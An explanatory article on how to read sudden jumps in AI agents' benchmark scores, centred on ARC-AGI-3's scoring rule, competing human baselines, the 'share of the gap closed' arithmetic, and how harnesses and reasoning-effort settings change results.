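# Closing the gap to human performance: how to read sudden jumps in AI agents' benchmark scores

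## What it means to close half the gap to human performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many recent benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools or controls over many steps to complete a task, such as repairing a program or playing a game. A score of 40% on such a test is hard to interpret on its own, so the makers of a benchmark often ask people to attempt the same tasks. The resulting human score, called the human baseline, depends on whom they tested and how they combined the results.

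The frontier score is the highest score that anyone has reported for any system up to a given date, and the gap to human performance is the distance between that score and the human baseline. In the summer of 2026, this gap shrank quickly on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the human baseline is 100%. The best verified AI score was about 0.5% in March, 7.8% on 9 July, 30.2% on 24 July and 62.7% on 3 September. The last increase closed nearly half of the remaining gap in about six weeks.

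The arithmetic behind that sentence is short:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (human baseline − old score)

For the step to 24 July, the formula gives (30.16 − 7.78) / (100 − 7.78), or 24% of the gap closed in 15 days. For the step to 3 September, it gives (62.7 − 30.16) / (100 − 30.16), or 47% in 41 days. The old and new scores can belong to different systems, and in both cases here they come from rival companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took it, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-6 Astra. The formula therefore compares two record-holders and doesn't directly measure how much any one model improved.

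### How ARC-AGI-3 is built

The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. Its tasks, called environments in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), are in effect small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of at most five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the result.

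Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to try things, see what happens, guess what counts as winning, then carry out a plan. Each environment has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers kept out letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing game, so that stored knowledge would help little. They assume only what they call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, collide and fall. To keep players from winning by luck, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated an occasional lucky win on a tutorial level.

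The 135 environments are split into three sets. The 25 public ones are for demonstration, and anyone can play them. The 55 semi-private ones are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' own servers, so there is a small risk of leakage. The last 55 are fully private, and the foundation uses them for its prize competition. It deliberately made the private environments harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

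It also keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. All the scores in the March-to-September series come from the semi-private set.

The harness is the software that connects a model to the game during a test. It passes observations and actions between them, and controls what information the model retains and which tools it has. The foundation's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, and carries forward only the notes it writes for itself.

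### What the score computes

The metric, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), rewards a system for finishing levels and for doing so in few actions. It counts only moves that affect the game, not the system's thinking.

The AI system is first scored on each level separately. The foundation had ten members of the public try each environment. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it (the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished). The system's score on the level is the ratio of the baseline to its own action count, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. It scores zero on a level it doesn't finish.

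Later levels count more toward an environment's score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of an environment with five levels, where the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 4, and fails level 5. It earns a quarter of the credit for level 4, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all environments.

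A system that is faster than the human baseline on a level gets extra credit, but only up to a ratio of 1.15. The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which gives 132%. A system's score for an environment is also capped at the weighted share of levels it finished, so extra credit on the early levels cannot make up for failing the last one.

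A system could score 62.7%, as Astra did, in very different ways. It could finish every level but take 26% more actions than the human baseline each time, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also match the human baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the weight and fail all the others. The total alone does not distinguish between these cases, so Astra's score does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games.

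The low scores are easier to interpret. A system that finished only the tutorial level of every five-level game, at human efficiency, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The best model at launch scored less than a tenth of that.

The rule also defines 100% as the score of an imaginary human player who matches the middle finisher on every level. Real people's scores vary a good deal around that mark. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

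### The scores from March to November 2026

The table gives each successive record in the series, with the share of the remaining gap that it closed.

| Date (2026) | Record-holder | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | – |
| about 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1.5% | 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | 6% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | 24% |
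| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 47% |

Scores showed almost no progress in the first three months. Two newer models fell short of the launch record: ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put them at 0.43% and 0.18%. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, but the foundation had reworded the prompt to invite models to keep notes for later turns, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the launch figure and those from Opus 4.8 onward come from slightly different tests.

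The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified frontier model to finish a whole game, and puts the cost of the full evaluation at close to $20,000. Two weeks later, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

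The September step may have started from a different score. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists all the foundation's scores by date, shows Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% on 2 September, the same day as GPT-6. If that score came from the Standard harness and was public first, then the old frontier score was 35%, and Astra closed 43% of the gap in about a day instead of 47% in 41 days. The models and games would be the same either way, so the time span in such a claim depends as much on when companies release models as on the technology.

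ARC Prize has continued testing, and by 22 November its list included Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% (28 September), GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% (29 September), Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% (13 October), Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% (9 November), Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% (10 November) and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% (17 November). These scores should not be added to the table above, because the list does not state which harness produced each one. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in a second harness that preserves more of the model's reasoning, and the later scores may well come from that harness too. Even so, they leave little doubt that the best systems now have almost no room to improve on this benchmark.

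A frontier score is also a poor guide to how AI systems in general perform. A week after GPT-5.6 reached 7.78%, xAI released Grok 4.5, which scored 0.32%. In November, when the top scores were 99% or higher, a new model from Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small, scored 2.55%.

### How the same share can describe very different gains

If humans score 100% on a benchmark, a system that improves from 10% to 55% closes half the gap to human performance, because it gains 45 of the 90 points it lacked. It has probably learned to do many things that it could not do before. A system that improves from 98% to 99% also closes half the gap, but it gains only one of the two points it lacked. On a set of 55 games, that gain is worth about half of one game.

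On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%. If both scores come from the same harness, GPT-6.2 closed 100% of the remaining gap by gaining 0.05 percentage points.

Near the bottom of the scale, the share of the gap closed can instead understate progress. The frontier score rose more than fifteenfold between March and 9 July, from 0.5% to 7.78%, but this closed only 7% of the gap. During that period, a model finished a complete game for the first time, which was arguably as interesting as anything that came later.

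The shares also can't be added together, because each step's share is measured against the gap left by the step before. The July step closed 24% of the gap, and the September step closed 47% of what remained. Together they raised the score from 7.78% to 62.7%, which closed 60% of the gap that existed on 9 July, not 71%. To get the combined figure, multiply the fractions left open after each step: 0.76 × 0.53 is about 0.40, so 40% of the gap was still open.

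Finally, the share of the gap closed depends on where the human baseline is set. If the foundation had put humans at 80% on the same scale, Astra's step would have closed 65% of the gap, even with every move in every game unchanged. Readers who see "half the gap" therefore also need at least the two scores and the baseline, and once they have those, the percentage adds fairly little.

### Four readings of the claim

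Someone who hears that AI has closed half the gap to humans may conclude that a benchmark score went up, that the system is better at the tasks tested, that it is more capable in general, or that AI progress has sped up. People move from one conclusion to the next without noticing, though each needs more evidence than the one before.

To establish that the score went up, testers should use the same tasks, scoring rule and harness on both dates, and preferably have no stake in the result. The two summer steps meet these conditions fairly well. The foundation did the testing itself. It takes donations from AI labs, but ARC Prize's testing policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the private games and does not let them change or hold back results. However, Opus 5 ran at only one level of reasoning effort (roughly, how long a model thinks before it acts) because the testing window was short,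 while Astra ran at six, and 62.7% is the best of the six. The score certainly rose, but some of the September step may come from this difference.

If a system is better at these tasks, it should also do better on similar games it hasn't been tested on. The 55 semi-private games are a sample, and a different 55 would have given a different score. Luck in the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points in July or 33 in September, and the public games offer some evidence that it doesn't. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, bringing the total to six of 25. But a developer could also produce such a gain by training a model on thousands of similar games, which would make it better at these tasks but perhaps at nothing else.

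That possibility is the main obstacle to the third reading, the one that makes headlines. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason as broadly as a human) to around this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the remark and the objections to it. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, was more careful. It called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what frontier models can do, but it declined to call Astra AGI and pointed out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

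This seems about right, as far as one benchmark can show. If a system has become more capable in general, its scores should also rise on tests that have nothing to do with small coloured grids. The foundation's own older tests are not much help in checking this. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, but slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2 (90.4% against 92.5%), and the two tied at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These older results are weak evidence that the July gain was narrow, because both models were already so close to the top that even a broad gain would hardly have shown up.

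A single step can't show that progress has sped up, because that requires comparing the speed before with the speed after. The frontier score rose by 1.5 points a day in July and by 0.8 points a day in the step to September. The gap also closed more slowly in the later step. At the July pace, the remaining gap would halve every 37 days, and at the later pace, every 45 days. So the step that closed nearly half of the gap was the slower of the two, and it sounds more impressive mainly because it took longer and started from a smaller gap.

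Both steps look sudden compared with the spring, when the record rose by one point in more than two months, but they don't establish that progress accelerated. The score squares efficiency and gives little weight to the early levels, so it barely moves while a system is still learning to get past the tutorial. Models may have improved a good deal in the spring without raising the score much. Establishing an acceleration would require a longer series of scores, and other benchmarks on which the best systems were neither near zero in the spring nor near the ceiling by the autumn.

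## Who the humans are

The shares of the gap given above for ARC-AGI-3 are all calculated with humans at 100%. The foundation could have chosen a different number. Any human baseline has to combine many people's scores into one, and the usual ways of doing this can give very different results.

Suppose five people try the same ten puzzles and solve 8, 8, 5, 5 and 4 of them. Their average is 60%, their median is 50%, and the best individual score is 80%. A professional puzzle designer, tested separately, might solve nine. If at least two of the five solved each puzzle, one could also say that humans can solve 100% of them, although nobody solved all ten. The table shows how an AI system that improves from 40% to 50% would compare with humans under each choice.

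| Human baseline | Score | Share of the gap closed | What a system at this level has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tester | 50% | 100% | Matched the middle of the group |
| Average tester | 60% | 50% | Matched what a tester picked at random would score on average |
| Best individual | 80% | 25% | Matched the strongest person tested |
| Specialist | 90% | 20% | Matched someone trained for the work |
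| At least two people solved it | 100% | 17% | Solved everything that any two people in the group could solve |

The best individual score depends on how many people took the test, since the best of 500 will usually beat the best of five. A specialist's score is the relevant comparison for whether a system could do a trained person's work, but a lot depends on which specialist is tested. The last row shows that the tasks are possible for people and isn't any one person's score. A system can match it but never exceed it.

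### 100% or 48% on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 refers to the last row of the table. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The scoring baseline described above includes only people who finished a level, so it doesn't show how well a typical tester did either. At launch, The Decoder warned in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that the 100% for people and the scores below 1% for AI came from different scales.

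The testers were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They earned $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game. The study covered 486 people and 414 candidate games, 135 of which ended up in the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games. By its counts, players finished the whole game in 145 of those plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

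The two-person rule can also let in very hard games. If only one person in ten can finish a game, two or more of ten testers still have a 26% chance of finishing it. The foundation sent games that failed the test back to their developers for changes, so some games had more than one chance to pass.

A typical tester scores below 100% because unfinished levels score zero and slow play lowers a score more than fast play raises it. Suppose five of ten people finish a five-level game, taking 14, 16, 20, 25 and 40 actions on every level. The other five finish only the first three levels, taking 20 actions on each. The baseline is 20 actions on every level. The five finishers score 100%, 100%, 100%, 64% and 25%, since the score for a game can't exceed 100%. The other five score 40% each, because the first three levels carry 6/15 of the weight. The average of all ten is 59%, even though the game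 counts as fully solvable by humans.

The estimate of 48% for the average tester comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which drew on the foundation's gameplay logs. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was arguing that the official harness understated its model's ability, but the number is plausible. In *momom2's Shortform*, a pseudonymous critic of the benchmark separately put the human average between 40% and 80%, based on a rough reading of the paper's graphs. The published plays allow a further check. For the five public games that exactly ten people played, the levels they completed would be worth 67% on average if everyone had kept to the baseline pace, and slower play would lower that figure.

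With the average tester's score of 48 as the baseline, the July step from GPT-5.6 Sol (7.78) to Claude Opus 5 (30.16) closed 56% of the gap, instead of 24%.

So AI already closed half the gap to humans in July, if "humans" means the average tester. However, the tester's 48% is for the public games, while both model scores are for the semi-private ones, which the foundation made harder for people as well as for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. If the average tester's score dropped by the same proportion, it would be about 28%, and Opus 5 would have passed it in July. People's scores probably drop less than that, because the baseline on each set comes from other people playing the same games. Still, AI would have closed 69% of the gap in July if the average were 40%, and 31% if it were 80%. The 56% is therefore rough, though it is the answer to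 a more natural question than the 24% is.

The foundation also changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median finisher. It explained that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a lucky run set the standard for everyone else. The change can make a large difference on a single level. If four people finish in 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions, the old baseline is 12 and the new one is 20, so a system that takes 20 actions scores 36% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The foundation put the net effect of this change and a higher cap on level scores at only about half a percentage point, but AI systems were finishing very few levels at the time, so they had little to gain from a more lenient baseline.

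### The human panel on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's earlier puzzle benchmarks show how far apart these baselines can be. For ARC-AGI-1, it listed a human score of 98%, which was the better result of the two people who had tried the private puzzles. The other scored 97%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. In that study, ten workers were assigned to each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

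ARC Prize (2025) published two human scores when it launched ARC-AGI-2: 100% for a "human panel" of at least two people and 60% for the average panel member. The leaderboard used the 100%. The LessWrong post criticizes this because a reader who sees 98% for the old benchmark and 100% for the new one would think the new one is slightly easier for people, when it is harder.

Much of the 40-point difference between the panel and the average comes from pooling people's results. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle independently, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.6%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so fewer than two people would solve some of them, but the foundation left those out of the evaluation sets, which guarantees the panel's score of 100%. Pooling also raises AI scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry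 in the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%. Comparing one AI system with a panel of people gives only the people this advantage.

Effort may explain the rest of the difference. The 407 participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fee for attending, so the quickest way to earn money was to skip the hard puzzles. The researchers counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a puzzle someone skipped after a brief look could count as a failure.

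Even the average is disputed. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says about nine or ten people tried each one. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%, the figure in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the post's earlier version. But Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and if the average was eight, the success rate would be the foundation's 60%. They also report success rates of 62% for all attempts, including those at puzzles they later dropped, 66% for attempts at the final puzzles, and 75% when each puzzle counts equally. The post argues that the large, easier training set raises the 75% figure. For the semi-private puzzles, which the foundation uses to rank AI systems, an average between 50% and 60% seems most likely.

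The date on which AI "passed humans" on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which of these human scores one uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about equal to the 53% estimate. By the end of 2025, a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had slightly exceeded that estimate, with about 54%. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% in early 2026, well above the 60% average. GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% in July was still below the panel's score.

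These later scores also suggest that the human average was low mainly because the puzzles were hard, or because testers earned more by skipping them. The LessWrong post discussed another possible explanation, that many puzzles have several equally valid answers, so even a perfect solver would have to guess which one the designers wanted. If that were true of most of the puzzles, scores would have stalled far below 92.5%.

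### Where OSWorld's 72.36% comes from

OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Its human baseline is 72.36%, which raises the question of why people missed more than a quarter of the tasks.

According to *OSWorld* (2024), the testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They tried all 369 tasks, and the researchers recorded how long each one took and whether the result was correct. Their score of 72.36% equals 267 out of 369, which suggests one recorded result per task. The median task took just under two minutes, though a significant number took 15 minutes or more. The same procedure on 100 tasks from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, gave 88%. So something about OSWorld's tasks or its unfamiliar software made it harder for the students, and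 carelessness alone doesn't explain their lower score.

Some of the failures are due to the tasks themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed every task in a later version of the benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of them. One task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the automatic check also requires a noon pickup, which the instructions don't mention. Other tasks are merely ambiguous. An instruction to align a text box could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear enough. Epoch notes that the original paper doesn't analyse why people failed, and Epoch assumes the causes were a mixture of unclear instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation.

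*OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides a sequence of human actions for every task, and most tasks need fewer than ten actions, according to Epoch's summary of the paper. This suggests that inexperience is another cause, since a few clicks can take a long time to find in an unfamiliar image editor.

Faulty tasks lower every test-taker's score, human or machine. If they explained the whole shortfall, about 72% would be close to the highest score anyone could honestly reach. If inexperience explained it, a practised office worker would score much higher, and a system that passed 72% would only have beaten beginners. Both causes probably contributed. With a tenth of the tasks broken, someone who got everything else right would score about 90%. A system that improved from 60% to 66% would close 49% of the gap to the students, but only 20% of the gap to that person.

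The tasks have also changed since the students took the test. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in a revision that Epoch dates to July 2025, and Epoch found that about 10% of the instructions had changed since then. People would probably do better on the corrected tasks too, so a model that scores 72% on them has matched the students' score on what is likely an easier test.

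### What to ask about the testers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks researchers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Researchers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they summarise people's results differently from the model's and don't use the average, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the companies' practices differed noticeably from it.

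The same questions apply to the benchmarks here, starting with sample size. ARC-AGI-3 had 486 participants, but only about ten tried each game. If five out of ten finish a game, the true share of people who could finish it might be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. An average over many games is more reliable, but the baseline for a single hard level can be based on just two or three people.

Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, testers could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff prompted them to stop, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so people often gave up or moved on long before time ran out. The foundation excluded sessions in which people raced through games with little effort, which it blamed on a misunderstanding of the payment scheme. But a person who makes a fair try and then moves on to an easier game still lowers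 the average.

Expertise seems to matter more on some tests than on others. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. On OSWorld, a few weeks of practice with the software would presumably raise people's scores noticeably. A specialist baseline would therefore be more informative for OSWorld than for ARC-AGI-2.

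### The case for a demanding baseline, and for the average

The main argument for a demanding baseline is that it fits the purpose of the ARC benchmarks. The foundation wants to find tasks that people can do and AI can't, and it says AGI will have arrived when it can no longer find any. For that purpose, it matters whether people can solve a puzzle at all, not how many gave up on it in a test centre. A demanding baseline also depends less on how motivated the testers were. And in practice, someone who needs a spreadsheet fixed will compare an AI system with a person who knows how to do it, rather than with the average of everyone who might try.

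The argument for using the average tester's score is that it gives a person's average over all the tasks, just as a benchmark score gives one system's average. It is also closer to what most readers understand by "human performance". Momom2 objects that the ARC-AGI-3 rules guarantee high human scores and calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their method to get the result they wanted.

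The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, but the best model at launch scored only 0.5%, far below even the average tester's estimated 48%. The choice of baseline matters most in the middle of the scale, where the summer's scores landed. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was above the estimated average but well below 100%, so it could count as better or worse than human. The average is the fairer test of whether AI has caught up with people, as long as the testers made a real effort. The 100% baseline is better for judging how much of the benchmark is left to solve.

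The choice matters less for Astra's results in the second harness, which preserves more of its reasoning. According to ARC Prize, Astra took fewer actions there than even the median finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

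## One model, several scores: how the test setup moves the result

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both tests used the same 55 games and differed only in the harness and the level of reasoning effort. A benchmark score always reflects the model together with its harness and settings, the amount of reasoning it may do, the scoring rule and the list of tasks. A change in any of these other factors can make the score jump even though the model is the same.

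### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an experiment that shows how the test setup can change a score. The company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, so its researchers looked through the model's attempts. They concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness, which limited the model's memory in two ways.

Before each move, the model writes private reasoning about what is on the screen and what it plans to do. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them, but without the reasoning it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens.

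OpenAI then connected the model to the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, and changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of deleting its oldest part. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

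The 25-point gain closed 29% of the gap to 100%, or 72% of the gap to the average tester's estimated 48%. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily have thought the gain came from a new generation of the model.

The experiment is convincing because the model, games and scoring rule were the same in both tests. If the model had seen some of the public games in training, that would have helped it both times. However, OpenAI ran the test itself. It also reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

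The experiment also raises the question of whether the test setup contributed to the step to Claude Opus 5 that July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had. ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. If OpenAI's complaint is right, some of the increase from 7.78% to 30.16% came from the interface.

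It is hard to say how much the settings affect the comparison between the two models. The Decoder's headline comparison is between OpenAI's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score is for the public games and the second is for the harder semi-private ones. If the two settings had also multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have reached about 22%. Opus 5 would still have been ahead, but its step would have closed 10% of the gap instead of 24%. This rough guess assumes that Opus 5 had nothing to gain from better settings.

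### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses, its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. It tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
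|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting moved Astra's score by 45 points. If ARC Prize had tested Astra only at low effort, it would have scored 17.5%, below Opus 5's record. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 at high effort. Astra's score at that level would have closed 35% of the remaining gap, compared with 47% for its best score. This comparison is still imprecise, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at different companies.

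More reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score, either. Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. *CORE-Agent*, a results page from Princeton University, also shows a lower score at higher effort, on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% at its ordinary setting and 42.2% at "High", which cost more. The scores on that page are all multiples of 1/45, so the difference is probably four tasks, and it could be due to chance.

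With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the scores, which were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. Every run also cost less than the corresponding run in the Standard harness. The score with no reasoning is the most surprising, because the model should then have little or no private reasoning to keep, yet changing the harness raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that increase presumably came from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation.

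The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness with the two settings changed, while the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage left out the caveat. Astra closed 99.9% of the gap left by GPT-5.6 Sol in the mixed comparison, but 60% when both models used the Standard harness.

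### Scores that changed after publication

Some of the scores also changed after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the same as ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published page gave 99.99%, which is close to ARC Prize's result at high effort. OpenAI may simply have switched to the better of the two runs, since it notes under its table that each score is the maximum at any effort.

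A model's lead can also change when a rival's score is revised. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but OpenAI first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then at 78%, and a day later at 83%. Astra's lead therefore doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank to 14.6.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, noting that companies can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that this helps their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late changes were normal, but wanted companies to state what they had changed. Some of the revisions favoured Anthropic's models, so they don't look like simply an attempt to make Astra look better. But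 unless companies disclose their changes, readers can't tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or made the setup more favourable.

### NVIDIA's system for Opus 5

NVIDIA's AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) is a harness that does much more than preserve a model's reasoning. NVIDIA first used it to speed up software that runs on its chips. It adds a lasting memory and a supervisor, which checks for unproductive loops and can redirect the agent to a different strategy. With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3, finishing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, or about 36 per level.

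In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA describes this as raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%, but later in the post it warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games and a different reasoning setting, while the 100% comes from the public games. Anyone can study the public games while building a system for them. Another harness, VISTA, had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5, and NVIDIA borrowed parts of its design.

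The public games allow a fairer comparison. When Opus 5 came out, 19 of the 25 had not been solved by any model in ARC Prize's tests, and AVO, running Opus 5, solved all of them. So the model could do far more than we would expect from its official score, at least on these games. We can't tell from this result which part of AVO was responsible for the improvement, or how well AVO would do on games its builders had never seen.

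### A common harness or a tuned one

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness is the fairest way to compare models. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with such a harness. If each developer brought its own harness, a higher score might come from better engineering around the model. Epoch AI adds that tailoring the harness to each model tempts people to keep adjusting it until the score on that benchmark goes up.

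OpenAI answers that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them with a handicap that ordinary users never encounter. Another argument is that the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so an AI system that can't is being compared with them under different conditions.

Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that the provider hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled results from both harnesses.

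A shared harness may not be neutral, however, because some models depend on its features more than others do. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on professional work, such as engineering designs and financial workbooks, in several harnesses. In one called OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 fully completed 20.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 21.1%, a gain of 0.6 points. In OpenAI's own Codex, the same two models completed 7.2% and 24.0%, a gain of 16.8 points.

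A developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in another company's harness, Cursor. Sun and colleagues found that, among well-engineered systems, scores varied about three times as much across models as across harnesses. The harness can still easily determine which of two similar models scores higher, or create an apparent jump.

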